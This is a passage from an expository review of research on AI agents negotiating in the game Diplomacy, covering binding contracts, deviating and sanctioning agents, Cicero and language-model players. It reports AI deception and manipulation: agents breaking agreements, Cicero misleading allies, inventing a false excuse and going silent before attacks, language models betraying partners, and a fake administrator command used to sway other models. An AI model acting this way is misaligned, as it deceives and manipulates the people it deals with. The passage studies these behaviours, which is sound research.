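Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only available contract is peace, which bars each player from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, or helping another unit do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once.

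The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed deals, which list the exact orders for every unit on both sides:

1. Each player can propose one contract to each of the other six.
2. Each player then chooses one contract from those it has proposed or received.
3. A contract takes effect only if both of its parties choose it.

Two players can also indicate that they would accept either of their proposals to each other. If they then rank the two proposals differently, the system picks one at random. Each player can make only one deal per turn, so a player who asks for too much is likely to lose the partner to someone else.

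### Working out what a deal is worth

The agents value a contract by simulating the next turn. They sample orders for the two parties from policies that respect the contract, and orders for the other five players from their usual policies. They then work out the resulting position and use a value network to estimate each player's chance of winning. They average these estimates over many samples to get the value of the contract.

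Restricting a policy only requires removing the forbidden orders and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Suppose a player would attack with probability 0.5 and choose two peaceful sets of orders with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Under a peace contract, the probabilities of the peaceful orders become 0.6 and 0.4.

Under Mutual Proposal, an agent compares its chance of winning with and without peace, and proposes peace if peace would improve it. It doesn't have to consider whether the other player benefits, because the other player makes the same calculation.

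Propose-Choose is harder because any set of orders for one player can go with any set for the other. The agent therefore samples orders for each side and keeps those that score well on a weighted sum of both players' chances. It then considers every combination of the remaining orders and picks a deal using the Nash bargaining solution. If a deal gives the players chances of $d_1$ and $d_2$, and they would have $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ without it, the solution is the deal with the highest product of gains:

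$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

Both gains must be positive. Suppose each player has a 0.10 chance of winning without a deal, and they are considering two deals:

| Chances under the deal | First player's gain | Second player's gain | Total gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.20 and 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.0020 |

The first deal has the larger product, although the second has the larger total gain. Ranking deals by the product favours balanced ones, which the other player is more likely to accept. It also doesn't require the players to measure their gains on the same scale. If we multiplied all of one player's values by ten, both products would be ten times larger and the ranking would stay the same. The same change could alter a ranking based on envy, guilt or summed rewards.

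A player's expected result without the deal depends on who else would deal with them. If the second player could get 0.14 by dealing with somebody else, they would reject the deal giving 0.20 and 0.12. The product for the equal deal would fall to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and a deal giving 0.13 and 0.17 would have a higher product, 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. A player with better alternatives therefore gets better terms. The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating bargaining between every pair of players and repeatedly updating what each could get elsewhere.

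All the negotiators use the same bargaining rule, so they avoid the clash between standards of fairness that could leave Anna and Ben with nothing. A partner with a different standard might reject their offers.

### The value of binding agreements

Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding and mixed negotiating agents with silent ones. Both kinds used the same policies to choose their unrestricted moves, so the difference in results came from the agreements. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of players who could negotiate.

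Most of this advantage came from leaving one player out of the negotiations. If six negotiators each won 2.49 times as often as one silent player, and the seven win rates added up to 100%, each negotiator would win about 15.6% of games and the silent player about 6.3%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. If all seven could negotiate, the average would be 14.3%.

### Agents that break their agreements

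The researchers then allowed agents to ignore their contracts, as the rules of Diplomacy do. They tested two simple kinds of deviator against negotiators that always kept their word:

- A Simple Deviator negotiates as usual and then chooses its orders as if it had made no deal.
- A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the deal. It compares the best orders it can find that break the agreement with the best that respect it, and breaks the agreement if that looks even slightly better.

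Deviators won almost three times as often as agents that kept their word, and Conditional Deviators did better than Simple ones. The agreements that had helped negotiators defeat players that did not negotiate also made them easy for Deviators to exploit. A negotiator that trusts its partner plans its moves as if a border is safe, and the Conditional Deviator chooses its own moves expecting this.

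These results count broken commitments, not lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero, uses a similar measure. Both kinds of deviator in the experiments by Kramár and colleagues choose their deals exactly as an honest negotiator would, and decide whether to keep an agreement only after making it. An agent that planned its betrayal during the negotiation might gain even more.

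### Refusing to deal and fighting back

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Both kinds of defensive agent keep their own agreements and behave like ordinary negotiators until somebody breaks an agreement with them. A Binary Negotiator then refuses any further deals with that player for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to reduce the deviator's chance of winning, by choosing the orders that maximize

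$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

$V_i$ is the agent's estimate of its own chance of winning, and $V_j$ is its estimate of the deviator's. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1, so the agent valued lowering the deviator's chance as much as raising its own. Suppose one set of orders gives the agent a chance of 0.16 and the deviator 0.20, while another gives the agent 0.14 and the deviator 0.12. The scores are −0.04 and 0.02, so the agent chooses the second set, giving up 0.02 of its own chance to lower the deviator's by 0.08.

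Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators greatly reduced their advantage, but they could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctions worked better, and deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents when the Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them. This protection has no downside as long as every agent keeps its agreements.

Retaliation resembles the reciprocity that opponent shaping produced in the prisoner's dilemma, but with two differences. It targets the player who broke the agreement, which the multi-player version of Advantage Alignment can't do. It also lasts until the end of the game, so that player has no reason to start cooperating again.

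### A deviator that waits

Conditional Deviators are easy to deter because they break agreements for tiny gains, often early in the game. To find a stronger opponent, the researchers designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps its agreements until two conditions hold:

1. The immediate gain from breaking an agreement is above a certain threshold.
2. The likely cost of retaliation is below another threshold.

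The second condition holds if all the deviator's partners are weak, or if the deviator and one partner are so far ahead of the others that this partner already has strong reason to attack. For example, if the deviator has a 0.50 chance of winning and its strongest partner has 0.40, betrayal can't make that partner much more hostile. Once both conditions hold, the deviator permanently starts behaving like a Conditional Deviator.

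Kramár and colleagues used a grid search to find the pair of thresholds that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. The table shows the results for the best settings.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often it won than Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
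| Games with a betrayal that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions removed nearly all the advantage of breaking agreements, so the agent kept almost all of them. The small advantage that remained comes from the best of many settings, so some of it may be luck. The high win rate after a betrayal doesn't show that betrayal caused the wins, because the agent waits for a favourable position before betraying and may often have been ahead already.

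The share of agreements kept is a limited measure of honesty, since a single broken promise near the end can decide the game. Human players, too, often keep their promises for a long time and then break one at a crucial moment. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game may encourage this, because it rewards betrayal when the victim can't respond effectively.

The Learned Deviator is also a fairly weak test of resistance to exploitation, because the researchers adjusted only two thresholds. Piche and colleagues, by contrast, trained a whole language model against their frozen agents. A deviator that could learn which promises to make, or which players to turn against each other, might find weaknesses that adjusting two thresholds can't reveal.

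### Why sanctioning may not last

A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its chance of winning to punish a deviator. If agents kept learning from their own results, those that punished less could do better, and sanctioning might disappear. Sanctioning Agents might also learn to break agreements themselves. Kramár and colleagues studied these incentives and concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation can be fully stable.

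Having more than two players adds to the problem. If Germany weakens France after a betrayal in Diplomacy, Germany bears the burden, but the other five powers also benefit from a weaker France, so each player would prefer that somebody else do the punishing. When nobody breaks agreements, an agent that has lost the tendency to punish plays exactly like one that still has it, so ordinary training does not reward keeping it.

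Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that playing several games with the same opponents or keeping a record of reputations could discourage late betrayals. Opponents could then punish a betrayal late in one game during the next. The Sanctioning Agents had no memory of earlier games, and each responded only when another player broke an agreement with it.

Very little of the agents' negotiating behaviour was learned. The researchers kept the policies and value networks frozen throughout and wrote the rules for making deals, breaking them and retaliating. Only the Learned Deviator's thresholds adapted to the opponents. The experiments therefore show that retaliation can deter betrayal in a game as large as Diplomacy, but not that selfish agents would learn to retaliate.

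Formal messages also removed much of what makes negotiation difficult. Everyone understood an offer the same way, and an agent could detect a broken contract by comparing it with the other player's orders. Contracts covered only the next turn, so players couldn't trade support now for support later, unlike the agents that took turns yielding. The researchers tested the agents only with other agents, and the reinforcement learning behind the underlying policies did not penalize departures from human play.

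### Contracts between language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether contracts, repetition and reputation can sustain cooperation among language models. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, in four small social dilemmas. Each model's instructions were to maximize its own points. The researchers compared four mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round.
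- With reputation, partners change every round, but players can see how a new partner has behaved before.
- With mediation, players can let a mediator act for them. They know in advance how it will act, depending on who else uses it.
- With contracts, players agree to payments that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which one to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually become more common.

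| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the history of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support cooperation among rational players in these games. In practice, mediation and contracts, which rely on enforcement, did best at first. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, so a group could succeed even if some members wrote poor contracts. Repetition, which needs no enforcement, did nearly as well once less successful models had become rare.

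Weak results make reputation a less promising way to stabilize sanctions. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. More information about earlier partners seemed to reduce cooperation further. Giving existing models a record of past behaviour was not enough, though models trained to use reputations might do better.

Contracts also distributed the gains unevenly. When all models were equally common, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A high average can therefore hide exploitation. However, Claude's results varied a lot between games, and its score rose to 0.80 after selection.

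These contracts concerned payments in games with a few moves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave language models a longer task. Two players cross a 4 × 4 board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. In one version, a player can promise to pay for the other's later moves and then refuse, just as a player in Diplomacy can promise support and then withhold it.

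The models can negotiate a contract before the game starts. In one form, a language model acting as a judge turns the agreement into code that transfers the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the judge rereads the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covers the proposed move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Without contracts, the models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help. On those boards, another type of contract lets the dependent player offer up to 20 points from its final score in return for help. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiments don't show whether different models would interpret an ambiguous promise in the same way.

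## Cicero and the joining of planning to dialogue

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero, which they call the first agent to reach human-level performance in full-press Diplomacy. Lewis and colleagues had found that bargaining agents drift away from normal English when they learn from reward. Cicero avoids this because its language model learns by imitating human messages, never from reward. A separate planner decides which moves the messages should be about.

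### From the board to a message

During each negotiation period, Cicero goes through five steps, and it updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. A model trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and from Cicero's own conversations.
2. A version of piKL, the human-regularized search behind Diplodocus, shifts these predictions toward moves that benefit the player making them. Cicero then chooses its own orders in response.
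3. Cicero forms an intent, which consists of the orders it plans to give and the orders it hopes the recipient will give.
4. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters remove bad candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest.

At the end of the turn, Cicero submits the orders from its latest plan. In an example from Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), the agent plays France, and its intent includes English support for a French move into Burgundy. The language model then writes a message asking England for that support.

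For the recipient's half of the intent, Cicero considers only orders that the recipient is fairly likely to give and that people would plausibly discuss at that point in the conversation. It then picks the ones that are best for itself.

Cicero's messages pass through several filters. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as a wrong province name, and they rejected 53% of the messages that the model generated in Cicero's games with people. Another filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but it also removed 24% of the others. A third filter predicts how the recipient would react to each of eight candidate messages, and drops the worst three if the choice makes enough difference to Cicero's expected score. This is meant to stop Cicero from telling a neighbour that it is about to attack.

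Some mistakes still get through. Playing Austria, Cicero once asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the same move.

### Planning around private conversations

Models that only imitate people are easy to fool. In one position, the imitation model predicted with 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model then predicted Belgium with 85% probability. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

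Planning corrects this by also considering what each move is worth. In another example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own forces. If England refuses, Cicero expects an attack and stays to defend. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. Cicero predicts what players will do from what they have said and what they stand to gain, without a separate lie detector for incoming messages.

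Since conversations are private, Cicero can't make one prediction that assumes every player has seen every message. If it is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France should not be able to react to that plan. Cicero therefore runs the search separately for each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player.

### What Cicero learned by imitation and by reinforcement

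To train a language model to follow a plan, the researchers needed to know what people were planning when they wrote their messages. Records of human games show only the messages and the final orders, and a player may have lied or changed their mind in between. Bakhtin and colleagues reconstructed the plans in four steps:

1. They removed the 5% of turns that seemed most likely to involve lies. To find these, a model estimated how likely somebody was to complain on the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn".
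2. They trained a second model on the remaining turns to predict orders from conversations.
3. For each human message, they cut off the conversation at that point, added an invented exchange in which both players say they have entered their orders, and had the second model predict those orders.
4. They trained the language model to write the human message given the predicted orders.

On a test set of 194 messages, the predictions included the orders mentioned in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

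The table shows how the researchers trained the main parts of Cicero.

| Part | Training |
|---|---|
| Language model | Imitation of human messages (12.9 million in 40,408 games) |
| Prediction of orders from conversations | Imitation of human games |
| Decision to send a message | Imitation, plus hand-written rules |
| Nonsense filters | Learning to tell human messages from corrupted ones |
| Estimates of each player's expected score | Reinforcement learning through self-play, without messages |
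| Policy that suggests further moves | Reinforcement learning through self-play, without messages |

Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken an enormous amount of computation, but leaving them out makes coordinated moves harder to predict. Suppose Germany has privately agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. If the observer predicts each player's orders separately, the predicted orders will fail to match half the time, although the real ones nearly always match. The researchers therefore penalized departures from a model that predicts all seven players' orders jointly, which preserves such matches without any messages. Against six agents that coordinated their moves, an agent using the resulting score estimates averaged 55%, compared with 47% for estimates learned by the method behind Diplodocus. In a population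 of agents that acted independently, the new estimates did worse, at 22% compared with 26%.

Reinforcement learning improved Cicero's play. Cicero scored an average of 32.0% against six agents that imitated people, but 25.8% when its score estimates came from human games alone.

### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes per turn to negotiate, and the researchers did not tell them that they were playing with an agent. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3%.

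Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. One player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody in the league identified Cicero as an agent. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect the time pressure helped it go undetected, since people also make mistakes when they have to write quickly. Longer negotiations might have been harder for Cicero.

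Diplodocus had averaged 27% in its tournament without messages, so Cicero's score alone doesn't show that it was good at negotiating. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because the opponents were different.

### How much the talk contributed

Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by changing how Cicero communicated in simulated games. The table gives the average score of one agent against six others.

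| Version of Cicero | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| About four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sends none and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Messages made a big difference against the imitation agents, apparently regardless of their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so the imitation agents became friendlier toward anyone who wrote to them a lot. Writing more had little effect against other Ciceros. An agent that neither wrote nor read messages lost about four percentage points, and some of that loss may come from ignoring useful information.

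The league games offer more direct evidence that conversation helped Cicero coordinate. The researchers compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given before the turn's negotiation began, and counted the moves in which one player supported another and their orders matched. There were 2.1 of these moves per game with the earlier orders and 2.6 with the final ones, compared with 3.5 for human players in the same games.

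*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tested the value of Cicero's messages in 180 games, each played by seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, those three wrote freely. In another third, only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest, the system replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

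In the best condition, where Cicero sent messages about moves, it gained about 0.2 more supply centres than it did with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 centres. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit from the content of Cicero's messages. However, copies of Cicero may respond less to good arguments than people do.

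### Games with people who knew about the bot

The same researchers ran 24 games with human players and told them in advance that they would face a computer. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so copies of Cicero would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Its supply centre counts are better evidence of its strength, because its average was higher than the human average with every power. As Austria, for example, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0.

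To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. Cicero and people each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded them in 10.9%. People persuaded Cicero in only 8.6% of their attempts.

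The measure can't show that the message caused the change, since a player may have found the move independently. People may also have resisted Cicero's suggestions because they suspected it was a bot. They could often tell, and by the end of a game their guesses had a score of 0.81, which combines how many bots they found with how often they were right. Meta had said that people in the league often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people, but those players did not know it was a bot.

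### How a truthful message becomes a broken promise

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its messages on the orders it planned to give, used mostly truthful turns to train the model that inferred people's plans, and filtered out messages that contradicted the plan. Two expert players, both members of the research team, judged unfiltered messages from 126 positions. They found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the board nor the plan.

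These tests measure whether a message matches the plan at the moment Cicero writes it. Keeping a promise also requires the plan to stay the same until the end of the turn, or Cicero to warn the other player if it changes. Suppose Cicero plays France and plans to stay out of Burgundy:

1. It truthfully tells Germany that it will stay out.
2. Italy then offers to help attack Germany through Burgundy.
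3. Cicero recalculates and finds that the attack is now worth more, so its plan changes.
4. A friendly message to Germany would now contradict the plan, and an honest one would give the attack away. The filters work against both, so Cicero may send nothing.
5. The turn ends, and Cicero attacks.

Cicero has broken its promise without writing anything that was false when it wrote it. The rule it uses to choose its orders shows how little a promise counts. Cicero picks the orders $a$ that maximize

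$$u(a) + 0.003\,\log \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is its expected score and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the imitation model gives to those orders after reading the conversation. If the promise makes staying out of Burgundy 100 times as likely as attacking, keeping it receives a bonus of $0.003 \times \log 100$, or about 0.014. Cicero therefore attacks if doing so would raise its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points. When it predicts what other players will do, it usually gives the conversation much more weight, with values from 0.001 to 0.3 in place of 0.003.

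The score estimates don't account for broken trust either. The model that produces them takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages, so its estimate for an attack is the same whether or not Cicero had promised peace. In this respect, Cicero resembles the Conditional Deviators that Kramár and colleagues tested, which broke an agreement whenever breaking it looked even slightly better. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the course of a game.

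### Evidence of deception in the transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI Deception* that Cicero engaged in premeditated deception, which they treat as worse than changing its mind. They quote Mike Lewis, one of its designers, as saying it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, and they looked for counterexamples in the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues consider this deception premeditated because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before making the promise to England.

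A change of plan can't explain this sequence. Cicero deceived England, but it is harder to tell whether it planned to. Its planner searches over the current turn's orders and doesn't plan a series of messages to win a victim's trust. For later turns, Cicero relies on a model that imitates people, and that model could well produce a reassuring promise unconnected to the plan with Germany. However, one of the filters gives preference to messages that lead the recipient to act in ways that help Cicero's planned orders succeed. If Cicero is about to attack, these can be messages that lead the victim to leave itself undefended. The system can favour such messages without having been trained to deceive.

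Another example is a clearly false statement that probably wasn't strategic. Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model had learned from human messages, which often mention players' personal lives. Bakhtin and colleagues had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this kind of invention, but some still got through.

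Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero could deceive, but not how often it did. Its 24 games with people provide a rate for one kind of dishonesty, broken commitments about specific moves. A program translated messages into moves and compared those moves with the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
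| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments to people half as often as people broke theirs to each other. But about half the messages the detector flagged were false alarms (its precision was 0.51). In one case, Italy promised to retreat if it was driven out of Serbia, and the detector classified this as a promise to move *to* Serbia. The detector found only 71% of the cases that experts identified.

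The comparison also depends on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per game, because Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game as a person did. Counting all recipients, the detector flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person, a much smaller difference than the one per message. The fairest comparison would divide by the number of commitments each side made, which the researchers don't report.

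The program also could not detect a false offer of alliance, because it checked only promises about particular moves. It might therefore have missed Cicero's promise to defend England.

Players thought Cicero was less honest than other people, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of human messages. But their suspicions were unreliable. Of the 162 human messages they suspected, senders had marked only five as lies. People admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other.

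### Silence and excuses

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that during negotiation Cicero stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else they would dislike. The language model produced messages that were honest about the plan, and the filter rejected all of them as strategically harmful. Cicero sometimes also went silent when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

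The published design explains only part of this, since the filter that estimates a message's strategic value removes at most three of eight candidates. Other filters may have rejected the rest, or Zijlstra may be simplifying. Either way, silence can mislead an ally who assumes the last friendly message still holds, and a count of false messages would not include that silence.

After making a move that an ally would resent, Cicero often began the next turn by apologizing and saying it would have changed its orders if it had seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use the excuse repeatedly with the same player. The ally would often accept the move as an honest mistake and keep cooperating, while Cicero kept its better position.

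Zijlstra thinks the excuse came from the human games, where people often write something similar after a silence. Dharna and colleagues instead present it as a strategy that Cicero learned through reinforcement learning, but the language model was never trained that way. The filters could not easily catch the excuse because they compared messages with planned orders, and the excuse was about the past. The evidence is one designer's recollections, without a count of how often this happened, but it suggests that Cicero could mislead its allies effectively without planning to lie.

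## Language models in Diplomacy with free negotiation

Cicero used a planner to choose its moves and a language model to write messages about them. Since 2023, researchers have had general language models do both jobs in full-press Diplomacy, first with instructions alone and later with reinforcement learning on whole games. Without a separate planner to tie the messages to the orders, whether a promise affects a move depends on the model's own reasoning and notes.

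### Paying players to disarm

Standard Diplomacy can't show whether models cooperate well as a group, because the seven players always divide a fixed total. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues changed three rules:

1. After each winter, a player gets one point for every supply centre it controls beyond its number of units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if somebody has 18 centres.
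3. Each player tries to maximize its own points, and nobody wins outright.

A power with five centres and five units earns no welfare points that year. If it disbands three units, it earns three. When the players own all 34 centres, they earn a total of 0 points a year if they keep a unit for each centre and 34 if they disband all their units. Total welfare therefore depends on how they play, as it does in Cleanup and Harvest. But a power without units can't defend its centres.

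The researchers proved that selfish players can sustain disarmament in a simplified version of the game. Each player starts with a home centre next to a neutral one, and the neutral centres all border each other. The players take their neutral centres, disband their units at an agreed time, and jointly seize the centres of anyone who deviates. With at least six players, nobody gains by deviating, unless the agreed time leaves exactly two years to play. In that case, a player can rearm and take undefended centres before the others have time to retaliate. Disarming earlier is better for everyone, but it works only if the players can rearm and punish together.

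If two players border the same neutral centre, there are two efficient equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which it gets the centre. Anna and Ben had the same kind of disagreement over the second hat.

The language models in the experiments date from 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Seven copies of a model played ten-year games, with three rounds of messages per turn. A group's score was the seventh root of the product of its players' average yearly points, so it was 0 if even one player earned nothing. GPT-4 scored highest, and Claude 2.0 also beat a policy that moved at random, but many of the other models did no better than that policy.

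The peaceful models were easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that played like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units in total, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a policy that Anthony and colleagues had trained for no-press Diplomacy and started taking centres. Once it had more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4 and disarmed to collect points. Even a single exploiter could profit. The models kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours and attributed peaceful motives to them even after they attacked. The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the models clearly lacked the ability to punish, which the theoretical equilibrium depends on.

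### A harness for any language model

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, returned to the standard rules and built software that lets any language model play without training. A movement turn goes as follows:

1. The software describes the board in text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units, the nearest centres to capture and the possible orders.
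2. In each negotiation round, all the models send messages at the same time, either privately or to everyone.
3. Each model summarizes the talks, states which agreed moves it intends to make, and rates every other player on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.
4. It chooses its orders using the board, its goals and its private diary.

The instructions for the third step state that the model won't have the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders. A model can therefore break a promise either because it changed its plan or because its summary left the promise out.

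To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The games had three negotiation rounds per turn and ended in 1925 at the latest. A model's score is the number of years it survives, plus the number of supply centres it holds, plus a bonus for winning early. If the years count from 1900, as the published scores imply, surviving to 1925 with ten centres gives 35 points.

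OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6, though the margins of error overlap at the top. Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. Survival alone earns 25 points, so Gemma's score is about what France would get by finishing with four centres. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, so the scores partly measure how well a model handles the rules. All these models now have newer successors.

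Duffy and colleagues also ran o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages. In those games o3 led by 3.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.65 with messages. They suggest that o3's good relationships made it less likely to attack its allies. If so, negotiation can hold back a strong player. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the difference between the two leads may be due to chance.

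The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, originally ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time, but only 24.1% of the time with a prompt that strongly urged attack. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with the aggressive one. Even the basic prompt told the models to expand aggressively, so these games don't show how ruthless a model would be without encouragement.

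### Promises and the orders that followed

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in France's messages and to judge whether France kept them in its next orders. They analysed eight games for each of four models. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 23.2% | 25.3% | 29.9% |
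| Defence | 18.9% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 78.1% | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the models are starting to act strategically, by breaking the promises that would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that a player can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to give a correct order to keep a promise of support. These models often got support orders wrong, so many of the broken promises may have been mistakes. The judging was also imprecise. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o's judgments at different settings agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement).

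These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises and was measured with a different detector.

A model's written reasoning can help separate mistakes from deliberate betrayal. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which covers nine newer models in simpler games, grades the reasoning behind each broken announcement on a five-point scale. The scale runs from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning strategically about breaking it, for example by noting that nobody will see. Such a scale could show how often a model playing Diplomacy had lost track of its promise.

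Some of the betrayals were clearly deliberate. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened to invade Italy unless it withdrew. Italy complied, but France wrote in its diary that its army was well placed to threaten Italy, and then invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire. Russia then took Ankara as well, and Turkey passed Russia information about Italy even as Turkey was being eliminated. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weak models and submits to strong ones. But Kimi-K2 also had the stronger position in the first game and the weaker one in the second, which may explain part of the difference.

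In a separate test of persuasion, all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to change their minds. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake command from an administrator had about the same success rate as the best of these methods but improved the other powers' ratings of Turkey more than twice as much. Mistral-Small controlled all six targets, and other models may be harder to fool.

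### How people and models try to win others over

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted Diplomacy players' messages into eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about others, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, expressing personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. They used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 human games.

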